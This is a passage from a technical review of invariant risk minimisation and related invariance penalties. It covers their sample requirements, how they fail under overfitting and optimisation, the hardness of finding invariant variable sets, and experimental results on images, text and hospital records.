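This gives little guidance on which value to use on a given dataset, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose one. The obvious method, comparing settings on the training environments, did badly in their experiments. On the original Colored MNIST, it would have selected an IRMv1 network with a higher test loss than the zero predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen their settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a learner wouldn't normally know.

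### How many examples a guarantee needs

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, analyse a constrained version of IRMv1, which minimises the loss among representations whose average squared gradient is at most $\varepsilon$. The penalty squares an average, so the usual bounds on sampling error don't apply to it directly. Ahuja and colleagues rewrite the penalty so that these bounds apply.

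Their main result concerns the linear regression model of Arjovsky and colleagues, with a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors that includes the correct one. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the squared distance between the learned coefficients and the correct ones is at most $\varepsilon$ if the total number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{16\,L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},$$

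where $L'$ bounds the derivative inside the penalty. (The original proof had an error, which they have since corrected.) With $L' = 1$, a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, about 2.8 million examples guarantee a distance of 0.1. Halving the distance takes 16 times as many. These numbers are sufficient, and the method may need far fewer in practice.

When the relation between the whole input and the label is the same in every environment, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation need similar amounts of data and approach the same predictor, so neither has a clear advantage. If some inputs are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it, ordinary training converges to the wrong predictor however much data it has.

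The number of environments is a more serious obstacle than the number of examples. The linear result assumes a stronger form of general position, so it needs at least as many environments as inputs. Ahuja and colleagues extend it to labels that are polynomials of degree $p$ in the hidden causes, but the number of environments then grows as the number of inputs to the power $p$. Ten inputs and a cubic relation would need on the order of 1,000 environments. The whole analysis uses a scalar last layer, so it doesn't cover what a richer $\mathcal{W}$ would require.

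Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM with ordinary training on variants of Colored MNIST, using between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. IRM had a lower test error whenever colour was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it. But when the hidden cause was the only source of the correlation, IRM's error was still 45%, compared with about 70% for ordinary training. They suggest that removing this kind of correlation may require more data.

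### Test functions that fit the noise

A richer $\mathcal{W}$ checks the predictor against more test functions, and some of these will correlate with the errors by chance. Suppose the penalty is the excess risk, measured against all combinations of $k$ test functions on $n$ examples per environment. Even for the correct predictor, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the measured penalty averages

$$\frac{k}{n}\,\sigma^2.$$

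For another fixed predictor, the measured penalty is roughly the true violation plus $k/n$ times the predictor's mean squared error. The second part is just more training loss. Writing $R$ for the loss and $V$ for the true violation, the objective becomes

$$R + \lambda\left(V + \frac{k}{n}R\right) = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda k}{n}\right)R + \lambda V.$$

The weight of the violation relative to the loss is $\lambda/(1 + \lambda k/n)$, which stays below $n/k$ however large $\lambda$ is.

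This limit matters when a spurious feature varies little between environments. In the three-variable example, the excess risk needs a weight of about 3,700 before the objective favours the cause $X_1$ over the effect $X_2$. With a single test function, 3,700 examples per environment could be enough, but the number rises to about 370,000 with 100 test functions.

In the extreme case, the test functions are flexible enough to match the error on every training example. The measured penalty then equals the mean squared error, so the objective becomes $(1+\lambda)R$, and minimising it is the same as ordinary training. The same happens with the two-predictor method if the environment-aware predictor memorises the training labels, because its loss falls to zero and the gap equals the other predictor's loss.

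Fitting the test functions on one part of the data and evaluating them on another prevents this collapse. However, any noise the functions have fitted then lowers the measured penalty, so small violations can go unnoticed. Kernels and regularised networks reduce the effective number of test functions, but are less sensitive to violations that only a rapidly changing function would detect.

### Networks that fit every label

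The penalty also becomes uninformative when the predictor fits the training data perfectly, which a large network can often do even when some labels are wrong. Under squared loss, every training error $f - Y$ is then zero, and so is its product with any test function. The IRMv1 penalty, the kernel penalty and the gap between predictors therefore all vanish, whichever features the network used. The training risks are also equal across environments, because they are all zero.

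With logistic loss, the IRMv1 penalty can become tiny even though the loss never reaches zero. If every output has the correct sign and magnitude 10, the derivative in the penalty is about 0.00045 in magnitude and its square is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A network can reach this point by making its outputs larger, without removing any spurious feature.

This explains why the penalty stops helping, but not whether a network that fits the data perfectly could still be invariant. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that, in a simple setting, any learning rule that fits all the training data, even by an arbitrarily small margin, violates the invariance conditions they study. They also give an algorithm that avoids a perfect fit and provably learns an invariant classifier in the same setting. They confirmed the theory on simulated data and on Waterbirds, a dataset of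 birds pictured against land and water backgrounds.

The result is especially relevant to large networks, and it fits earlier findings that invariance penalties have little effect on them. It also helps explain why Colored MNIST is a favourable case. The IRMv1 networks there had a training accuracy of 70.8%, so they hadn't memorised the random labels and the penalty could still differ between predictors.

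### Getting stuck at the zero predictor

Even with unlimited data, gradient descent can fail to minimise the IRMv1 objective, which can be non-convex under squared loss. Kamath and colleagues found that standard optimisers sometimes stopped at local minima, so they listed all the relevant stationary points instead. This is possible with two binary inputs but not with a neural network.

One of these traps appears without any spurious feature. Let the predictor be $vX_1$, where $X_1$ has correlation $a$ with the label in every environment. The objective in each environment is

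$$\tfrac12(1 - 2av + v^2) + \lambda\,v^2(v-a)^2.$$

The penalty is zero at the best value, $v = a$, but it is also zero at $v = 0$ and positive in between. Once $\lambda$ exceeds $4/a^2$, this hump gives the objective a second minimum near zero. With $a = 0.5$, the threshold is only 16, and at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ gradient descent from any $v$ below 0.249 ends at about 0.001. This is probably why Huh and Baidya so often saw IRMv1 end at the zero predictor.

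Starting with a small $\lambda$ and raising it later avoids this trap, but the network first learns the ordinary solution, so the penalty then has to remove a spurious feature that lowers the loss. Even at the invariant solution, using colour would lower the loss and raise the penalty. With fixed weights on the two terms, the result depends on how their gradients balance.

In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues treat the loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty as separate objectives. A solution is Pareto optimal if no change can improve one objective without worsening another. Minimising a weighted sum with fixed weights can't reach every such solution. Suppose three predictors have (loss, penalty) values of $(0, 1)$, $(0.6, 0.6)$ and $(1, 0)$. All three are Pareto optimal, but every weighted sum gives the middle one a higher total than at least one of the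 others. Their optimiser instead adjusts the weights at each step to meet a stated preference among the objectives. The user still has to choose that preference.

### A different average of the gradients

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, connect the penalty to total variation, a tool from image processing that adds up how much a function changes across its domain. One version integrates the size of the gradient, and another integrates its square. If a function climbs linearly from 0 to 1 over a distance $\delta$, the first version gives 1 for any $\delta$, while the second gives $1/\delta$ and so penalises steep edges heavily.

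Lai and Wang let the last layer $w$ depend on the environment, which makes the IRMv1 penalty a squared total variation of the risk with respect to $w$. They propose replacing the average squared gradient with the square of the average gradient size. Suppose the gradients in two environments have sizes 0.1 and 0.1 for one predictor, and 0.2 and 0 for another. The IRMv1 average is 0.01 for the first predictor and 0.02 for the second. The new penalty is 0.01 for both, so it penalises a large violation in one environment less than IRMv1 does.

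The equivalence requires that the representation already be uncorrelated with the environment and that the environment affect the risk only through $w$. These are strong conditions, and they assume much of what IRM is supposed to achieve.

Their analysis does clarify why one value of $\lambda$ can't suit every representation. For each $\Phi$, they prove that some weight $\lambda_\Phi$ makes the penalised average risk equal to the worst-case risk. When the variation isn't zero, rearranging that equation gives

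$$\lambda_\Phi = \frac{\text{worst-case risk} - \text{average risk}}{(\text{total variation})^2}.$$

A fixed $\lambda$ can't match this for all $\Phi$ at once. But calculating $\lambda_\Phi$ requires the worst-case risk, which the learner doesn't know, so the theorem gives no practical rule for choosing $\lambda$. Lai and Wang leave an adaptive $\lambda$ to future work.

Their experiments show gains over IRM but not always over ordinary training. One task was to predict the prices of houses built after 1950 after training on older houses, with each decade as an environment. The test error was 0.82 for IRM and 0.44 for both the new penalty and ordinary training. On photographs of celebrities, where smiling correlated with gender, the new penalty raised test accuracy from 82.5% to 83.5%.

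### What the penalty does while the weights are small

Networks usually start with small weights, and the IRMv1 penalty is negligible at that stage. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, show this by expanding several invariance penalties around zero. They borrow the method from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which uses the first few terms of an expansion of a magnet's energy to describe how it becomes magnetised.

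Their basic model has one feature $X$ and two layers, so the prediction is $\beta X$ with $\beta = w\theta$. (Here $w$ and $\theta$ are both trainable weights.) Let $c_e = \mathbb{E}_e[XY]$ and $q_e = \mathbb{E}_e[X^2]$, and let a bar denote the average over environments. With $m$ environments, the IRMv1 penalty is exactly

$$\frac{\lambda\,\beta^2}{m}\sum_{e}(c_e - q_e\,\beta)^2.$$

Multiplying this out gives terms in $\beta^2$, $\beta^3$ and $\beta^4$. Since $\beta$ is a product of two weights, these terms are fourth, sixth and eighth order in the weights. The loss contains the second-order term $-\bar c\,w\theta$. If both weights are 0.01, this loss term is $10^{-4}$ times its coefficient, while the leading penalty term is $10^{-8}$ times its coefficient.

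At first, then, which features grow depends only on the loss. With weight decay of strength $\mu$, a feature starts to grow when $|\bar c|$ exceeds $\mu$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Features with a stronger average correlation grow faster. In the original Colored MNIST, colour has an average correlation of 0.7 with the label in training, and shape has 0.5. If each had its own pair of equally small weights and there were no weight decay, colour's coefficient would be about 14 times shape's by the time colour's weights had grown a hundredfold.

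When the penalty begins to act, it hardly distinguishes spurious features from stable ones. Its leading coefficient is the average of $c_e^2$, which measures how predictive a feature is rather than how much that varies across environments. The coefficient is 0.25 for a stable feature with $c_e = 0.5$ in both environments and 0.26 for a spurious one with $c_e = 0.4$ in one and 0.6 in the other. The V-REx penalty also starts at fourth order if the environments have equal risk at zero, but its coefficient is the variance of $c_e$, which is 0 for the stable feature and 0.01 for the spurious one.

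Suppose $q_e = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$ in the formula, and each feature is trained separately from small weights. The spurious feature stops growing early, at a coefficient of about 0.14 or less, once $\lambda$ exceeds 10.4. The stable feature also stops early once $\lambda$ exceeds 11.7, so the useful range is only 10.4 to 11.7. At $\lambda = 10$, the spurious feature reaches 0.46, more than the 0.40 it would reach without any penalty. Wang and colleagues predicted this kind of irregular path for IRMv1, with sharp drops at large $\lambda$, and observed it in two-layer linear models. The broad differences between penalties persisted in small ReLU networks.

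A richer set of test functions may not help at this stage. For a feature and label with mean zero, a Gaussian kernel penalty on the output has the same leading term as IRMv1, up to scale. By contrast, penalties that match average features across environments have a second-order term, so a finite weight can stop a spurious feature from growing. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, with $\bar c = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.2$, this happens at a weight of 1.05. But these penalties also suppress a stable feature if its average differs between environments, as the earlier objection to domain adaptation suggests.

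They also found that the penalties began to damage stable features at lower weights with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. Adversarial training against a classifier that predicts the environment gave results that varied widely between random seeds.

### A search that is hard even with unlimited data

Better optimisers can't remove every difficulty. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether, in linear regression with two environments whose covariances are known exactly, some set of variables has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in both. Checking one set takes two small regressions, but $d$ variables have $2^d$ subsets, or about a billion when $d = 30$.

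They prove that this question is NP-hard, so no algorithm can answer it in polynomial time for all inputs unless P = NP. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a regression problem. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause holds, where a clause joins three conditions by "or". Seven of the eight possible combinations of truth values satisfy each clause.

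1. For each clause, create seven regression variables, one per satisfying combination, and add one extra variable. A puzzle with 100 clauses gives 701 variables.
2. In the first environment, make the variables uncorrelated and give each a covariance of 1 with the label. Every selected variable then has a coefficient of 1.
3. In the second environment, choose the correlations so that the coefficients are all 1 only if the selected set contains the extra variable and exactly one combination per clause, with no contradictions between clauses.

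An invariant set then exists exactly when the 3SAT puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding invariant sets would also solve 3SAT. The two problems also have the same number of solutions. Gu and colleagues use this to show that, under a randomised translation, the search remains hard even when the data identify the right answer, so the difficulty doesn't come from having too few environments.

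Approximating an invariant solution doesn't avoid the problem, because an algorithm that always came close to one, with a squared prediction error below $1/(20d)$ of the label's mean square, would also solve the puzzle. Ordinary regression doesn't have this difficulty, since it only involves solving linear equations.

The theorem is about selecting observed variables, so it applies to FAIR but not directly to IRMv1 with a learned representation. It is also a worst-case result, and particular cases can still be easy. For example, under the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the covariance method of Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues recovers the invariant features quickly from two environments. The hardness does not come from using a larger $\mathcal{W}$, because it already arises with linear predictors.

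Gu and colleagues propose a cheaper method for problems with more structure. For each variable, they first measure how much the best prediction from that variable alone differs between environments. Call the root-mean-square difference $v_j$. After scaling the inputs to have a pooled mean square of 1, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{E}_{tr}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \mathbb{E}_e\left[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\right] + \gamma \sum_j v_j\,|\beta_j|.$$

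This problem is convex, so every local minimum is global. In the three-variable example, $v_j$ is 0 for $X_1$ and about 0.061 for $X_2$. As $\gamma$ increases, the solution moves gradually from ordinary least squares to $\hat Y = X_1$, which it equals exactly for any $\gamma$ above about 44.

The simple version is guaranteed to find the right variables only if they are uncorrelated with each other in every environment. Otherwise, when a true cause is the only predictor, its coefficient can change with its correlation to another cause, and the method would penalise it. Gu and colleagues handle this by comparing predictions from sets of up to $k$ variables. A larger $k$ allows more complicated dependence between the causes, but the computation required rises towards that of the exhaustive search.

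## What experiments with neural networks show

A simple test of whether a larger class $\mathcal{W}$ of last layers helps in practice would be to train the same network on the same environments with IRMv1 and with a nonlinear penalty, tune both equally, and compare them in an environment not used for training or tuning. Most published experiments don't quite do this. Tests of nonlinear penalties tend to compare them with ordinary training, and tests of IRMv1 tend to leave nonlinear penalties out.

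### Planted punctuation and beer reviews

Chang and colleagues tested their gap penalty, which compares a predictor that receives the environment as an input with one that doesn't, on 25,000 positive and negative film reviews. They split the reviews into two environments and put a comma or a full stop at the start of every sentence. The comma marked positive reviews and the full stop negative ones, with 90% reliability in one environment and 70% in the other. In the test data the reliability fell to 10% and 30%, so the punctuation usually indicated the wrong label. The comparison method also selected a passage and predicted the label from it, but was given no information about the environments.

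| | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Test reviews where the passage included planted punctuation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gap penalty | 78.90 | 72.25 | 78.24 |
| With the gap penalty | 86.65 | 87.05 | 0.00 |

The penalty removed the shortcut completely. However, Chang and colleagues chose the settings on validation data in which the punctuation carried no information. This favoured models that ignored punctuation, and only the method with the penalty had a $\lambda$ that could be tuned towards ignoring it.

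They didn't compare it with IRMv1, and detecting this shortcut doesn't require a nonlinear check. A predictor that used only the punctuation would output one of two values, and the best log-odds would be $\pm2.20$ in one environment and $\pm0.85$ in the other. No single scale is optimal in both, so IRMv1 would penalise this predictor too.

Chang and colleagues' second dataset, a collection of beer reviews, had no planted shortcut. The reviews rate appearance, aroma and palate separately, but these ratings tend to rise and fall together. To build environments, the researchers measured how well a linear regression could predict one rating from the others. They drew 5,000 examples for one training environment from the quarter of the reviews with the smallest errors, and 5,000 for the other from the next quarter. The validation data came from the remaining half, where the ratings are least correlated.

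They then compared the selected passages with sentences that human annotators had marked as relevant, using the F1 score, which rewards selecting relevant words and avoiding others. With 20-word passages, the gap penalty scored 53.5 for appearance, against 14.5 for the better of two methods without it. The scores were 48.0 against 22.6 for palate and 42.6 against 35.8 for aroma. Validation accuracy hardly differed; for appearance, it was 81.3% with the penalty and 82.6% for the better alternative. The penalty clearly changed which words the model used, but this could not be seen from accuracy alone. Again, the experiment did not include a linear penalty for comparison.

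FAIR, the adversarial method of Gu and colleagues, selects among observed variables in a regression. Success at that task would not show that adversarial test functions help a network that learns its own features from images or text.

### Synthetic environments

Yang and colleagues tested the Cramér–von Mises penalty, which checks whether squared errors vary with the predicted value. They first used a linear simulation in which $Y$ is $2X_1$ plus noise and $X_2$ is $Y/2$ plus noise. Both noise distributions have two peaks, because the penalty needs non-Gaussian noise to work in a single environment. With 2,000 training examples, they searched a grid of 10,200 coefficient pairs so that a poor optimiser couldn't affect the result. The predictor from ordinary training had a mean squared error of 2.86 on data like the training set, but between 8.93 and 13.86 after three changes to how $X_2$ was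 generated. With $\lambda = 10^6$, the penalised predictor's error stayed between 4.01 and 4.03 throughout, almost the same as the correct predictor's.

The penalty worked less well with a neural network. In the nonlinear simulation, the cause $Z$ is uniform between $-2$ and 2, $Y$ is $\log(1+e^Z)$ plus noise, and the network receives only the sum and difference of $Z$ and an effect of $Y$. Yang and colleagues trained a small network on 2,000 examples and averaged the results over 50 runs. The first column of numbers gives the root-mean-square distance from the correct predictor, and the others give mean squared errors.

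| Predictor | Distance | No shift | Sign flip | Tripled noise | Strong sign flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.50 | 3.06 | 2.41 | 5.01 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 0.41 | 0.84 | 2.39 | 1.19 | 4.08 |
| $\lambda = 500$ | 0.41 | 1.07 | 1.95 | 1.24 | 3.01 |
| $\lambda = 5{,}000$ | 0.67 | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.58 | 2.30 |
| Always the mean of $Y$ | 0.59 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Correct predictor | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

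(The row for the mean follows from the set-up, since $Y$ has a variance of about 1.35.)

Every penalty weight that Yang and colleagues tried improved on ordinary training under all three shifts. However, no weight brought the largest of the three errors below 2.30, while a predictor that ignored its inputs would have had an error of 1.35. Yang and colleagues suggest that chance variation makes the measured penalty positive even for the correct predictor. A large penalty weight $\lambda$ can then favour a worse function that happens to have a smaller penalty on the training sample. They add that the network's limited accuracy and the optimiser may also contribute.

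In another linear simulation, an observed variable $A$, equal to $-1$, 0 or 1, shifts $X_2$ by $0.3A$. Yang and colleagues compared their penalty with DRIG and with anchor regression, which penalises errors that $A$ can predict. The worst-case error was 13.85 for ordinary training, 12.68 for DRIG and 6.56 for anchor regression. The Cramér–von Mises penalty reached 4.22 without $A$ and 4.11 with it, so nearly all of its advantage came from the shape of the noise rather than from the environments. They didn't include IRMv1. With unlimited data, the linear check would also select $2X_1$, because the shift changes $\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)f]$ by 0.09 times the squared coefficient on $X_2$. Chance variation would hide such a small difference in a sample of a few thousand.

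The real data came from single cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. The task was to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others with linear predictors. Training used 11,485 untreated cells and 1,865 cells from up to ten interventions, and testing used 50 interventions on other genes. When only one of the ten interventions was available in training, the worst-case error was 1.113 for ordinary regression, 0.993 for DRIG and 0.731 for the Cramér–von Mises penalty. With all ten, the errors were 0.821, 0.688 and 0.729. The penalty therefore helped most when there were few environments, and adding more barely reduced its error. Combining it with DRIG gave errors of 0.721 with one intervention and 0.677 with ten.

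These numbers are optimistic for every method with a setting to tune, because Yang and colleagues report the result from whichever setting did best on the test data. They also chose to test on the 50 interventions where ordinary regression, fitted only to untreated cells, had the largest errors. This suits a test of robustness, but it makes ordinary regression look worse than it would on typical interventions.

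### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, published the DomainBed test suite in 2020 to compare methods under the same conditions. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results as showing that carefully tuned ordinary training often beat specialised methods, including IRM, across several benchmarks.

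These comparisons depend heavily on how one chooses $\lambda$, the learning rate and other settings. One can pick the settings with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, or choose them using data from the test environment.

Using the test environment to choose settings inflates results partly through luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 60%, and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The best of the 20 will score about 65.6% on average, although it is no better than the others.

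Choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy in the test environment also provides information about which features to drop. On the coloured digits, a small $\lambda$ gives higher accuracy in the training environments, where colour helps, but accuracy in the reversed environment is higher when $\lambda$ is large enough to suppress colour. Ordinary training has no setting that directly suppresses colour, so it gains much less from tuning on the test environment. A comparison tuned this way no longer tests whether the penalty can find an invariant predictor from the training environments alone.

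Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, offer an explanation for IRM's poor results that doesn't depend on tuning. They point to features that barely overlap between environments, which they expect to be common when representations have many dimensions. In their version of the coloured digits, class 1 makes up 90% of the images from one source and 10% from the other, and colour depends on both class and source. A network can then use colour to guess the source, and the source to guess the class. IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once the strength of the colour correlations exceeded 0.75, which is how reliably a digit's shape predicts the label.

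This dataset would be a useful test for nonlinear penalties. Colour doesn't reveal the source of every image, so full invariance still rules out using colour. When the colour correlations have strength 0.9, about 99% of green images from the first source belong to class 1, compared with only 10% of green images from the second.

Choraria and colleagues consider a different problem, in which even the causes of the label lack a stable relation to it. Let $Y = X_1 + cX_2$ plus noise, where $c$ is 1 in some environments and $-1$ in others, and the inputs and noise all have variance $\sigma^2$. An invariant predictor has to drop $X_2$, which gives a mean squared error of $2\sigma^2$. Grouping the environments by $c$ and fitting an invariant predictor within each group reduces the error to $\sigma^2$, if we know which group a new environment belongs to. A predictor trained with a nonlinear penalty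 would also drop $X_2$, so a larger $\mathcal{W}$ can't solve this problem.

### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis modify IRMv1 in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) but keep its scalar last layer. They start from a weakness of the gradient penalty. If the summed training risk is at most $\delta$, and the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$ as $w$ changes, then in every training environment

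$$\left|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right|^2 \le 2L\delta.$$

A risk can't fall below zero, so it can't be steep when it is already close to zero. A network that achieves a low training loss by using spurious features therefore also has a small penalty.

Yoshida and Slavakis's remedy is to imitate environments that differ more than the real ones. They square each example's gradient before averaging, whereas IRMv1 averages first, and this change makes it possible to extrapolate the penalties. If the penalties in two environments are 0.2 and 0.1, weights of 1.5 and $-0.5$ give an extrapolated penalty of 0.25. One version of the method uses the largest extrapolated penalty, and another adds the variance of the penalties across environments. The drawback of squaring first is that label noise contributes to the penalty, so even the correct predictor usually has a positive penalty, which training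 can lower by shrinking the predictor's outputs.

The first test was a linear regression with five invariant and five spurious inputs, with settings chosen on data from the training environments. When the two environments had noise levels of 0.2 and 1, the error in the invariant coefficients fell from 0.80 with IRMv1 to 0.22 with the largest-penalty version. With more similar environments, at 0.2 and 0.6, it fell only from 1.42 to 1.01. Setting every coefficient to zero would have given an error of 1 in the invariant coefficients and none in the spurious ones, so none of the methods solved this harder problem.

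They then trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 12 million parameters, on four datasets. One of them, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of objects in seven classes.

| Test accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9 ± 0.6 | 28.4 ± 0.1 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 57.7 ± 0.3 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 74.3 ± 1.1 | 75.5 ± 1.4 | 58.4 ± 0.5 |
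| IRMv1 with variance term | 68.1 ± 0.4 | 74.8 ± 0.5 | 75.9 ± 3.8 | 58.4 ± 2.1 |
| IRMv1 with largest penalty | 66.8 ± 0.6 | 73.5 ± 0.4 | 72.7 ± 3.9 | 59.0 ± 1.1 |

The large gains are all on the coloured datasets, where Yoshida and Slavakis chose settings using the test environment. On PACS and VLCS, they used held-out data from the training environments. Averaged over those two datasets, ordinary training had the highest accuracy of the ten methods they tried, at 67.2%, with the variance version only 0.05 points behind. The coloured datasets also differ from PACS and VLCS in having a single planted shortcut that reverses in testing.

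Other choices in the set-up can matter more than the penalty. Ordinary training reached 57.7% on VLCS in the experiments of Yoshida and Slavakis, who tested on only one source, but 77.4% in those of Lu and colleagues, who averaged over all four test sources. That 20-point difference is far larger than any difference between methods in the VLCS column.

### Shortcuts in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRMv1 can remove shortcuts from text classifiers. They used DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They kept this model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers, so ordinary training and IRMv1 adjusted the same weights.

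They created shortcuts in three ways. In the simplest, they inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in testing. In another, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they kept more of the examples in which some existing property of the text agreed with the label. These are the accuracies on the reversed test data, with ordinary training first and IRMv1 second:

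| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews (%) | News topics (%) | Film genres (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines the inserted word | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Biased selection of examples | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRMv1 did better in all nine cases, but it was 2 to 12 points less accurate on data like the training set. Choosing between the two methods by accuracy in the training environments would therefore have favoured ordinary training every time. Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ by accuracy on the reversed data. That choice can explain only a small part of the gain for inserted words that depend on the label. On book reviews with 20% label noise, every $\lambda$ from 50 to 125 gave between 63% and 68% accuracy, compared with 11% for ordinary training.

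Label noise matters more. On news topics with clean labels, ordinary training reached 80.7% and IRMv1, with the chosen $\lambda$, reached 73.3%. With 25% label noise, ordinary training fell to 30.9% while IRMv1 reached 80.5%. Noise makes the genuine text less useful in training, so the inserted word becomes relatively more useful.

The results for a hidden common cause are less convincing. In the search for $\lambda$, ordinary training beat every version of IRMv1 on all three datasets and at all four noise levels, usually outperforming the best version by 1 to 3 points. Grunenwald and colleagues nevertheless write that IRMv1 did consistently better. The search may disagree with the main results because it averages over different strengths of the shortcut, but IRMv1's advantage depends on the set-up.

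Another experiment used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in online biographies. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of one training environment, 80% of the other and none of the test data. With 25% label noise, IRMv1 raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%. On the hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, accuracy rose from 8% to 47%.

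The gain almost disappeared when the shortcut was an actor's name in a film review. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted names at a frequency of only 5%, usually pairing Morgan Freeman's with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. IRMv1's accuracy was 74.5% with $\lambda = 10$ and 70.4% with $\lambda = 100$, compared with 73.9% for ordinary training. The larger weight made the classifier far less sensitive to misleading names. It was right 67.1% of the time when the name contradicted the review, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training, but it was about 4 points less accurate than ordinary training on unmodified reviews.

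Keeping the language model fixed probably helped IRMv1. A linear classifier with 768 inputs can't memorise 80,000 noisy labels, so the penalty can still differ between predictors. Both methods used the same pretrained features, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the difference in their results. But the results may not hold when the whole language model is fine-tuned, a case Grunenwald and colleagues leave to future work.

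### Predictions for a new hospital

Hospitals are a more natural kind of environment because they differ in which measurements they take and how they record them. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained models with about 40 million parameters to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours. They used patient records from three hospitals for training and tested the models on a fourth.

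Their method has two additional terms. One trains the features so that a classifier can't tell which hospital a patient came from. The other finds the best linear last layer $w_e$ for each hospital and penalises the differences:

$$\sum_{e,e'} \|w_e - w_{e'}\|^2.$$

Training can shrink this linear penalty by scaling up the features, without making the predictor more invariant. The distance penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues rejected has the same problem.

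Zhang and Li measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. At the new hospital, ordinary supervised training reached 0.819 and the full method 0.842. Removing the hospital classifier reduced the full method's score to 0.831, and removing the linear penalty reduced it to 0.834. Zhang and Li give no error bars, so the 0.008 gain from the linear penalty could be chance. They did not test IRMv1 or a nonlinear penalty.

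### Which differences come from a nonlinear check

None of these gains can be attributed to a larger $\mathcal{W}$. Chang et al. and Yang et al. show that nonlinear penalties can improve on training without them, but they don't show that IRMv1 would have done worse. In the other studies, the largest differences come from linear penalties, in experiments where the researchers built the environments around a known shortcut and then reversed it.

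Grunenwald and colleagues review earlier work on text that found similar results. On WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring distribution shifts, IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. In experiments on whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but more when researchers constructed the environments to differ in a known bias.

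Settings usually matter less than the environments when a planted shortcut reverses completely, but they can determine the outcome when the gain is small, as with the actors' names. The models are also small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about large pretrained models.

A fair test of $\mathcal{W}$ needs a problem where the linear check is known to fail, such as Kamath and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST with 10% label noise. It also needs to measure loss as well as accuracy, because the exact linear and fully invariant solutions on this problem are equally accurate and differ only in confidence.
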